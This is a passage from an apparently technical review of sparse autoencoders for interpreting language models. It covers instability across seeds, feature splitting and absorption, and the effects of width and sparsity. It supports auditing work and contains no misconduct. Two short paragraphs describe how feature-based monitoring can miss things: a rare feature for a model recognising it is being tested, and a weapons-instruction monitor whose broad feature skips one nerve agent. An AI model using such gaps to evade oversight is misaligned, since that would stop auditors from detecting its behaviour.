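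- **Enough varied data.** For 16,384 features and a $k$ of 64, the formula gives about $10^{363}$ activations. A version that Hillar and Sommer prove for randomly drawn data still needs about $10^{182}$. Analysts typically train on $10^9$ or $10^{10}$ tokens, and ordinary text never contains most combinations of features.
- **The spark condition itself.** Song and colleagues show that it holds if the encoder can recover every $k$-sparse $f$ from $Af$, because two lists that give the same activation would then have to be the same list. But training only rewards an SAE for rebuilding the activations it sees. Trained dictionaries also often contain nearly opposite directions, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out. An exactly opposite pair would break the condition, since equal amounts of the two cancel.

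None of this proves that runs must disagree, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The data requirement in particular looks far too strict. Song and colleagues used artificial data with 80 true directions, eight of them active at a time. Even the weaker bound would require about 260 billion examples for this data, yet 50,000 were enough to recover the directions closely.

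Nelson and colleagues prove a version with weaker assumptions, which allows some reconstruction error and requires features to be nearly independent only in combinations that actually occur. Two SAEs then agree on directions and strengths up to a margin that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem doesn't give the size of that margin for errors as large as those of real SAEs. On artificial data, a more powerful encoder cut the error almost to zero and raised the average cosine between runs to 0.999. On Pythia 160M, lower error didn't bring more agreement. The same encoder had the lowest error of the four designs they tried, but its average cosine was 0.797, slightly below the 0.813 of a plain TopK SAE. They conclude that the main obstacle left for this design is optimisation, which is consistent with the stalling that Tang and colleagues describe.

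Even when two runs learn similar directions, they can activate different features on the same token. Nelson and colleagues also checked which features were active on each token for those plain TopK SAEs on Pythia. Of the matched features active in at least one of two runs, only 40% were active in both. With 40 active features per token, the runs agreed on about 23. This may be partly because a dictionary can allow several equally good descriptions of one activation. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that sometimes activates different features.

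### Two dictionaries for one plane

Two runs can also agree about a region of activation space and still divide it differently. Suppose that some activations lie in a plane and point in every direction within it. Run A learns features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B learns features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point of the plane lies between two neighbouring directions of each dictionary, so each can rebuild any point from at most two features. For the point $(1, 0)$, run A needs only its feature at 0 degrees, while run B adds its features at 60 and 300 degrees:

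$$(1,\ 0) = 1 \cdot (0.5,\ 0.87) + 1 \cdot (0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Each feature of run A is 60 degrees from two features of run B and 180 degrees from the third, so its best cosine similarity is 0.5. At the usual threshold of 0.7, all six features count as orphans, yet both dictionaries can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly.

A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has the same loss with either dictionary. An L1 penalty is lower for run A's dictionary at $(1, 0)$, where the strengths sum to 1 instead of 2, but lower for run B's at $(-1, 0)$. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, these differences cancel. The penalty would be lower overall for one dictionary only if the activations clustered around that dictionary's directions.

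Run B's directions are run A's reversed, so PW-MCC, which ignores sign, would give the two dictionaries a perfect score. That score would be misleading for an SAE whose feature strengths can't be negative, because features at 0 and 180 degrees respond most strongly to opposite points.

Even a single direction can have many descriptions. In many language models a few tokens have enormous activations, nearly all along one direction. In the middle layers of the ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, that direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The paper proves that a TopK SAE can rebuild such a direction $v$ exactly in infinitely many ways. One way is to use two tilted features,

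$$d_+ = \cos\theta\; v + \sin\theta\; u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\; v - \sin\theta\; u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. At equal strength their sideways parts cancel and only $v$ remains. Since $u$ and the angle $\theta$ are arbitrary, two runs can choose pairs that have little in common.

An L1 penalty does break this tie, because the tilted pair needs a total strength $1/\cos\theta$ times that of a single feature along $v$. The paper tested this on GPT-2 by adding a small L1 penalty to TopK training. Among the 50 features whose removal most harms the model's predictions, the share that recurred in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Across the whole dictionary, the share rose only from 46% to 57%, so the dominant direction explains a small, conspicuous group of unstable features but not most of the disagreement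 between runs.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

The most detailed evidence on unstable features comes from Gerasimov and colleagues. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, a $k$ of 64 and a billion tokens of web text in the same order. They took one run as the anchor and estimated, for each of its features, the probability of finding a counterpart in another run:

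$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{ \max_j \cos\!\left(d_i,\, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}.$$

The sum counts the other runs in which at least one decoder direction has a cosine of 0.7 or more with $d_i$.

This reappearance probability averaged about 0.75, but its distribution has two peaks, with few features near the average. About half of the features were stable, which Gerasimov and colleagues define as recurring in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose found a larger share of orphans because they used wider dictionaries and a stricter rule.

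Unstable features mostly respond to spelling. A language model described them with phrases such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", while it described stable features as responding to things like reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". Among features whose descriptions worked reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 correctly distinguished unstable from stable features in 88 of 100 cases using only their descriptions. A plausible reason is that word fragments can be grouped in many ways that serve reconstruction about equally well.

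More training reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. As Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The share also depends on the layer. In a separate comparison of GPT-2's layers it was 22% at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. The type of SAE mattered as well:

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
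|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 12% | 50% |

The results for TopK fit the idea that a larger $k$ leaves more room for alternative descriptions. ReLU's greater stability fits the idea that a penalty on strengths helps to choose between them, though ReLU also reconstructs less well. These figures compare only decoder directions, so ReLU's advantage can't come just from counting rules that require the encoders to agree. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also compares only decoders and finds ReLU more stable than TopK on all eight models it tested, which makes the opposite result of Song and colleagues harder to explain.

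### Is the instability noise?

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy much the same region in every run, whereas noise should scatter differently each time. A simple classifier that learned to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run recognised them about as well in another, with an F1 of around 0.7. The unstable directions also had a lower effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions fills. It was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main dimensions of the unstable set in one run captured the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that runs with different seeds often learn different bases for a shared subspace, as in the example of the plane. Ghosh and colleagues also interpret this result as ambiguity about the basis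 rather than noise.

The comparison with a plane only goes so far, because the shared region has roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, well over half of the space, and two random subspaces of that size overlap a lot by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared the overlap with chance for a related group, the features that lean towards the dominant direction. It scored the overlap between seeds from 0 to 1, where 1 means that one subspace contains the other. GPT-2 scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.36, compared with 0.04. The overlap is therefore partial and exceeds chance in both models, though only slightly in GPT-2.

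Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could cause this kind of instability by building artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The learned features still covered the same plane more often than expected by chance.

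The 20 features in that experiment's plane were real, but no run identified them individually. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true directions by clustering activations in which a single unstable feature was active, though their method relied on knowing how many directions there were. So two bases for the same subspace need not be equally correct, since the network may use particular directions that the SAE's training can't single out.

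A control on an untrained network also suggests that the features that recur across seeds depend on what the network learned in training. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features was far lower than for a trained network across a wide range of matching thresholds, although descriptions of the features could still score well.

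Lim and colleagues provide separate evidence that instability follows a pattern. A classifier they fitted to one run did almost exactly as well on a second seed's dictionary as one fitted to that dictionary. But features in crowded regions are more stable, which fits poorly with the subspace explanation, since one might expect alternative bases to arise there.

These results make it hard to argue that instability is pure noise. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that every unstable feature comes from a choice between bases. Some may still result from poor optimisation.

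### How much do unstable features matter?

Unstable features could reflect real structure and still contribute little. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. They then measured how much variance the remaining features explained, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when given the damaged reconstruction. On both measures, removing unstable features did little harm, much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

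Orphans can be more common among the highest-ranked features than among random ones, even though this test suggests that an auditor could mostly ignore them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that about 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Seven of the ten models showed a similar pattern, though it was milder in some.

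The two results are compatible because a random group contains few of the features behind the reversal. Most of those are the tilted features that jointly rebuild the dominant direction, and they make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Their importance is also partly an artefact, because removing one leaves the sideways parts of the others uncancelled, which distorts the activation. In four models, removing only the sideways parts caused 88% to 100% of the damage. When the test instead replaced a feature's strengths with other values it normally takes, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, but only 28% of Pythia 1.4B's did. Analysts who choose features by how much damage their removal causes may therefore choose ones that depend on the seed. Across the whole dictionary, important features were slightly more likely to recur, with a correlation of 0.11 to 0.19.

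Averages over ordinary text can also hide a rare but important feature. Suppose a feature is active on two tokens in a million, perhaps when a model recognises that someone is testing it, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.00001, whereas removing one of GPT-2's top 50 features raises it by about 0.1. Since rare features also match worst between seeds, such a feature could easily be an orphan. An auditor therefore can't dismiss it just because unstable features have a small effect on average.

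## How does dictionary size change which features are found?

Two auditors who train their own dictionaries will probably choose different widths as well as different seeds. A new seed changes the features but leaves their level of detail about the same, while a new width can change the level of detail too. A property with one feature in one auditor's dictionary may therefore have five in the other's, or none.

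### Feature splitting

A small dictionary might have a single feature for punctuation, while a dictionary several times as wide might instead have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. This replacement of a broad feature by several narrower ones is called feature splitting.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a dictionary with one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features in its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025), the Anthropic team conjectured that a large enough dictionary might arrive at a set of "true features".

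Wider dictionaries also have features for concepts that narrower ones leave out. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that the rarer a concept was, the wider a dictionary had to be to contain a feature for it. The nominal widths overstate the difference between the dictionaries, because 65% of the features in the widest were dead, compared with 2% in the narrowest.

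Splitting doesn't prove that the network itself distinguishes the narrower concepts. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data, which consisted of two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions and so had two true features. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features still had a lower loss, counting both error and sparsity penalty, than the best dictionary of two. The extra features fitted the scatter inside the clusters, which had no finer structure.

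Conversely, a dictionary that has fewer features than there are properties can lower its error by merging properties that tend to occur together.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a broad feature remains but does not activate on cases that a narrower feature covers. Chanin and colleagues found the standard example in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature activated on words that begin with S but not on "short", which had its own feature.

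The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let $p$ be the direction of the parent concept, "begins with S", and $c$ the direction of the child concept, "is the word *short*". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is $p$ for other S words and $p + c$ for "short". With a separate feature for each concept,

$$p + c = 1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c,$$

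and the strengths sum to 2. Now replace the child's direction with one that points halfway between the two. Training usually holds directions at length 1, so the new direction is $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and

$$p + c = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the L1 penalty has fallen from 2 to about 1.41. Other S words still activate the parent feature at strength 1, so their reconstruction and penalty are unchanged. The parent feature now responds to every S word except "short".

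Training can reach this solution gradually. Shi and colleagues describe a series of dictionaries in which the child's direction takes over a growing part $\delta$ of the parent's. If all directions have length 1, the penalty on "short" is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$, through 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$, to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Each small step lowers the loss, so nothing stops the process halfway. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but the merged feature uses one of the $k$ places instead of two, and the SAE can use the spare place to reduce its error elsewhere. The derivation doesn't need superposition, since the two directions don't overlap.

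In Gemma, the intervention results match this account. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature at that word, the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, dropped by more than 6. Removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "begins with S" direction from the "short" feature, so that feature was carrying the parent's information. This example covers one feature in one dictionary, but across many dictionaries they measured average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Those rates come only from first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

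These gaps are hard for an auditor to notice. Analysts usually check whether the property is present when the feature is active (specificity). Absorption doesn't reduce specificity, and the passages that activate the feature most strongly look as convincing as before. To find a gap, an analyst has to test whether the feature is active whenever the property is present (sensitivity). Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept.

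Suppose an auditor monitors a feature for instructions on making weapons, and the dictionary also has a feature for one particular nerve agent. The broad feature could respond to every weapon except that one. Averages over many weapons would hardly show the problem, since all the misses involve the nerve agent. If the auditor instead removed the broad feature to see how the model behaves without the concept, the model would still represent the concept wherever the narrower feature encodes it.

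### When splitting and absorption are optimal

The derivation above compares two particular dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary for an SAE with an L1 penalty, no feature is active only when another one is. For example, a dictionary that has both "dog" and "labrador" as ordinary features, with "dog" active on every labrador, can always be improved.

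The reason is the same trade at any angle. Let the cosine between the two directions be $s$. Moving a small amount $\delta$ of the parent's direction into the child's saves $\delta$ of the parent's strength for each unit of the child's, and adds about $\delta s$ to the child's. The penalty therefore falls by about

$$\delta\,(1 - s),$$

which is positive unless the two directions coincide. Splitting removes the conflict by giving each breed its own feature and dropping "dog". Absorption does nearly the same, except that one of the narrow categories is "a dog of no breed listed elsewhere". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting.

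Under an L1 penalty, splitting also has no natural stopping point short of the data itself. If an activation uses several features, a single feature pointing straight at it could rebuild it with a strength equal to the activation's length, and

$$\Big\| \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\| \;\le\; \sum_i f_i .$$

The single feature never incurs a larger penalty than the original features together, and it incurs a smaller one whenever they point in different directions. With unlimited width, the best dictionary has a feature for every distinct direction in which the data lie, apart from activations so close to the SAE's bias that the penalty outweighs the gain from representing them. Real dictionaries are far too narrow to reach that limit, but it means that an analyst can't expect the features to stop changing beyond some width, at least with this kind of SAE.

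Dorrell checked the rule on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on text like the training text, but some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal, and they describe ideal solutions that a real encoder may not reach.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also use the word "absorption", but for a different event, in which several children collapse into their parent. In their model, each child's direction is the parent's plus a part of its own, of length $\alpha$, and several children can be present together. Representing $a$ children separately costs $\lambda a$ if each active feature costs $\lambda$. Representing them all by the parent costs only $\lambda$, plus an error of $\alpha^2 a$ for the lost detail. The parent alone is cheaper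 when

$$\lambda > \alpha^2\, \frac{a}{a - 1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. When only one child is present, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss, because either option activates one feature and the child's own feature leaves no error. Which concepts collapse therefore depends on how strongly the analyst penalizes active features and on how often related concepts occur together in the text.

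Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 artificial settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent direction alongside directions for the children's details. Tests on Pythia 160M support the idea less directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced their preregistered measure after finding that it depended mostly on the number of children in a family, though the replacement held up on held-out word families.

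### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested the 2023 conjecture about true features. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). Most of their evidence comes from eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to test completeness. The method inserts features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, the feature carries information that was missing, and they call it a novel feature. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information the smaller dictionary already represents. They call this a reconstruction feature, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

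Testing every combination of features would take far too long, so the researchers sorted the larger dictionary's features by their highest cosine similarity with any direction in the smaller one. On GPT-2, adding features below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and adding features above it tended to raise it. The threshold was 0.4 on two Gemma 2 dictionaries, so a cosine similarity of 0.7 does not indicate "the same feature" in every dictionary.

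Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding those features to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and no feature in the smallest dictionary has a cosine similarity with it above about 0.3. When that phrase appears, the smallest dictionary's error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's. Seeds explain little of this difference, since 94% of the features in two dictionaries of equal size with different seeds had a counterpart in the other dictionary.

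Some reconstruction features resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, which ordinary splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider dictionary can instead have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles, this reduces the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, as in absorption. The wider dictionary no longer has separate features for "blue" and "square", even though it contains no more information about colours or shapes.

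Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with meta-SAEs. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, so it expresses each feature as a sum of a few more basic ones. Theirs had 2,304 meta-features and used about four of them for each of the 49,152 features in a GPT-2 dictionary. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and the feature for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

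Given descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-features with the ordinary SAE's directions, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that a large dictionary's features are often compositions of features that a smaller dictionary contains separately.

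The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which leaves much of each feature unexplained. Shi and colleagues also object that the method decomposes an SAE's weights without testing whether the network uses the resulting parts. Absorption could also explain the same result. If "scientist" always accompanies "Einstein", training moves some of the "scientist" direction into the "Einstein" feature, and a meta-SAE will find it there even if the network has a separate direction for each.

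Leask and colleagues infer that no width gives a canonical set of features, because small dictionaries miss information and some features in large ones are combinations. They call the choice of width "subjective" and advise analysts to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task. When they used a single feature to classify text from eight datasets, the effect of width on accuracy differed between datasets. Their advice is awkward for an audit, because two auditors can both follow it correctly and end up with different dictionaries.

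### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a definite list of features does exist and that wider dictionaries recover more and more of it. They assume that every activation is exactly $A f$, where $A$ holds $M^*$ true directions and $f$ is a list of non-negative strengths with at most $K$ non-zero entries. The directions must also satisfy

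$$\|A v\|_2 \ge \gamma\, \|v\|_2 \quad \text{for every } 2K\text{-sparse } v,$$

with a fixed $\gamma > 0$. This strengthens the spark condition, which requires only that $Av$ is not zero when $v$ isn't.

The theorem of Hillar and Sommer compares dictionaries of one size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues prove uniqueness across sizes. Take any other dictionary of $M$ features that meets the same condition and reproduces every activation exactly with at most $k$ features. Then:

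- $k$ cannot be smaller than $K$, however many features the dictionary has.
- If $M$ is smaller than $M^*$, then $k$ must be at least $2K$.
- If $M = M^*$ and $k = K$, the two dictionaries contain the same features.

Leaving out even one true feature therefore doubles the number of features needed to represent at least one activation. The theorem doesn't rule out redundant dictionaries wider than the true list.

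The coloured shapes, where nine features with one active replace six with two active, don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes that every set of $K$ features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, a single "blue square" direction can't reproduce every mixture. Colours that exclude each other break the assumption, and so does a child feature that never occurs without its parent. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases in which splitting and absorption lower the loss.

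#### The recovery principle

Real dictionaries are too narrow to hold every feature and never reconstruct activations exactly. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which true feature $i$ is active, in order from the most to the least common, and let

$$T(M) = \sum_{j > M} p_j$$

be the total for all features after the $M$-th. A dictionary of width $M$ that uses the right sparsity $K$, and whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible, recovers every feature with

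$$p_i \ge C\, T(M),$$

where $C$ depends on neither $M$ nor $M^*$. A wider dictionary has a smaller tail, so it recovers the same common features and some rarer ones as well. The principle covers both a feature's direction and the inputs on which it is active. It assumes that no feature always comes with another.

If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width, so a dictionary 256 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only about 16 times as many. Simulated SAEs did much better than this guarantee.

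A third theorem extends the principle to families of a parent and its children, where recovery means that some feature is active on the right inputs. Absorption doesn't spoil this result because Peng and colleagues assume that the child is much stronger than the parent on some inputs. To absorb the parent, the SAE would have to subtract a multiple of the child's strength from the parent's. The difference would be negative on those inputs, and an SAE's strengths can't be negative. Their objective also caps the number of active features instead of penalising strengths.

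#### Tests from 512 to 131,072 features

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million of these vectors, using nine widths from 512 to 131,072 and raising $k$ from 32 to 128 as the width increased.

A feature counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, in the dictionaries at all five larger widths. Of the features in the 4,096-wide dictionaries, 73% were persistent for the Gemini model and 69% for Nemotron. When features were matched by when they are active instead, 60% were persistent for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. The clusters from k-means, a standard method that assigns each text to one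 group, shrank as their number grew, whereas wider SAEs kept about as many broad features and added narrow ones.

The 4,096-wide dictionaries are a favourable example. Persistence was lower at the other two widths for which Peng and colleagues also trained a second seed on the Gemini model:

| Width | $k$ | Matched in another seed of the same width | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
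| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% (eight larger) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% (five larger) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% (two larger) |

The share of features that recur under a new seed falls as the dictionary widens, as Paulo and Belrose had found on Pythia. The number that recur still rises, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, as expected from the recovery principle. Part of the fall in share may come from training, since all three widths were trained for the same number of steps and the widest had a larger $k$.

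Comparing the last two columns shows how much of the change is due to width. Widening the smallest dictionary loses many more features than changing its seed does. At 32,768 features, nearly half fail to recur under a new seed, and requiring a match in two wider dictionaries removes only a few more. Differences between two wide dictionaries of different widths may therefore come mostly from the seed.

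To test the effect of training text, Peng and colleagues next trained 16,384-wide dictionaries on the full collection and on four subsets of it, such as the datasets drawn from Wikipedia and those that were not. Between 26% and 59% of features had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum 15%. Some pairs shared training text, which makes matches more likely, but the comparison with principal components is fair because those were computed from the same text.

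For the third test they used concepts with known parents and children: the first letters of words, cities within countries and continents, and the classification of species. For each category they picked the single feature that best identified its members and scored it on held-out examples. On average, scores for both parents and children were highest at dictionary widths of 65,536 or 131,072.

In some families the parent feature was lost and then returned. The figures below are for words beginning with "a" and give the share of words with each two-letter start on which the broad "a" feature was active:

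| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those words instead of the general "a" feature, and their directions each contained some of the general "a" direction. At the largest width, the narrow features remained, but their directions no longer contained the general "a" direction.

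Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing true directions to atoms and learned directions to molecules, since a learned direction can be a mixture of true ones. Suppose that a network represents the concepts "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for one feature learns a mixture that responds to all pets. With two, it learns "dog plus pet" and "cat plus pet", and no feature covers pets in general. With three, it can represent each concept separately. They also find mixtures of unrelated meanings. One feature in a 4,096-wide dictionary responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the widest dictionary has separate features for these. This analysis treats the widest dictionary's features as the atoms, so it can't show that those features are the network's true directions.

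#### What limits the evidence

The return of the parent feature supports the theory less than it first appears to, because $k$ rose along with width. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower dictionaries the larger $k$, the parent no longer disappeared at intermediate widths. They infer that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. If so, the extra active features brought the parent back, and the extra width may have had little effect. The persistence results depend less on $k$. With $k$ at 128, 59% and 64% of the features in the 4,096-wide dictionaries still appeared in every larger dictionary.

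Matching features by direction can also hide absorption, because a feature can count as a match across dictionary sizes even when gaps in what it detects appear or disappear. At a width of 2,048, the broad "a" feature missed about three quarters of the words beginning with "ab". Its direction was still mostly the widest dictionary's "a" direction, with a weight of 0.92, so it would very probably count as a match at a threshold of 0.7.

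Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which give one vector per text, while an auditor usually studies a language model's activations at each token and layer. They name those activations as the natural next test, but one comparison suggests that the results may not transfer unchanged. In their wider dictionaries, a feature's frequency predicted its persistence well, with scores between 0.80 and 0.92 on the scale where guessing gives 0.5. But on Pythia 70M, Lim and colleagues found that frequency predicted recurrence across seeds poorly. The two studies define frequency and recurrence differently, so the gap may not be due to the models alone.

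### Where the two positions conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what each group counts. Peng and colleagues count how many features of a narrow dictionary survive in a wide one, while Leask and colleagues count how many features of a wide dictionary are missing from a narrow one. Both numbers can be high at the same time, because the wide dictionary has many more features. Even if every feature of a 4,096-wide dictionary survived in a 131,072-wide one, they would make up only 3% of the wider dictionary. Both groups agree that small dictionaries are incomplete.

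The two papers do disagree about what the additional features are. Leask and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries increasingly contain combinations, so more width leads away from atomic features. Peng and colleagues expect the combinations to break up again, provided that $k$ is large enough. Their theory could explain the earlier result. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, width grew 128-fold while the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44. Training an SAE with so few active features favors combining concepts, and extra width provides room for the combinations.

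Dorrell's result makes it doubtful that a wider dictionary and a weaker penalty would be enough for an SAE trained with an L1 penalty to learn both a parent feature and its child. With any nonzero L1 penalty, however weak, an optimal dictionary can't contain both an ordinary parent and its child at any width. The theorems of Peng and colleagues concern a cap on the number of active features, which is closer to a TopK SAE. The two theories are therefore compatible, and together they imply that the features found depend on the type of SAE as well as its width.

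One piece of evidence favours the idea that combinations break up. Among the features that best identified words by their first letters, the median cosine fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, as if the features had stopped sharing a common part. But $k$ also doubled between those two dictionaries, so the cause is again unclear. A more direct test would be to train meta-SAEs on wide TopK dictionaries of one language model, with $k$ held fixed in one series and raised in another. If the Einstein feature still broke down into "scientist" and "Germany" at the largest $k$, that would be serious evidence against the atomic theory. If it no longer did, much of the apparent effect of width would be due to sparsity.

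## How do the sparsity setting and the training data change the result?

In the experiments on dictionary size, the number of active features (L0) often changed too, so it was hard to tell which of the two mattered. Analysts mostly treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a right value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

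### Too few or too many active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first built artificial activations from 50 known orthogonal directions, each representing one property. On average, 11 properties were present at once, so the true L0 was 11. Some properties tended to occur together, while others tended to exclude each other. The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 features on these activations at three settings.

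With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true directions exactly. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture that also included part of the directions of properties that often occur with its own, and a negative part of the directions of properties that rarely do. With an L0 of 18, many features were correct, but others were mixtures.

A small case shows why a low L0 leads to mixing. Suppose that "court case" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "formal tone" has $(0, 1)$, and that the SAE may use only one feature at a time. At a formal text about a court case, the activation is $(1, 1)$, and the correct "court case" feature leaves a squared error of 1. Now tilt that feature slightly, to $(1, \varepsilon)$ rescaled to length 1. The error becomes

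$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ if both are present,} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ if only the court case is.}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first error falls from 1 to 0.80, while the second rises from 0 to only 0.01. For small tilts, the first error falls by about $2\varepsilon$ and the second rises by about $\varepsilon^2$, so some tilt lowers the loss no matter how rarely the two properties occur together.

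Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for any number of features. When $k$ is below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the loss, so the problem is not that training gets stuck. In a test with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct dictionary with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary.

The proof doesn't quite match the experiments. It leaves out the SAE's bias terms, and its formula implies that any two properties that ever compete for a place should mix positively. In the experiments, uncorrelated properties didn't mix and anti-correlated ones mixed negatively. The missing bias terms probably explain the difference, because a bias can supply the average amount of a missing property.

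Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. At an L0 of 5, this would lead them to choose the wrong dictionary, because the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had 4.88. Correcting the L0 setting late in training doesn't fully solve the problem. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong features, whereas those that started at 20 and came down to 11 ended up correct.

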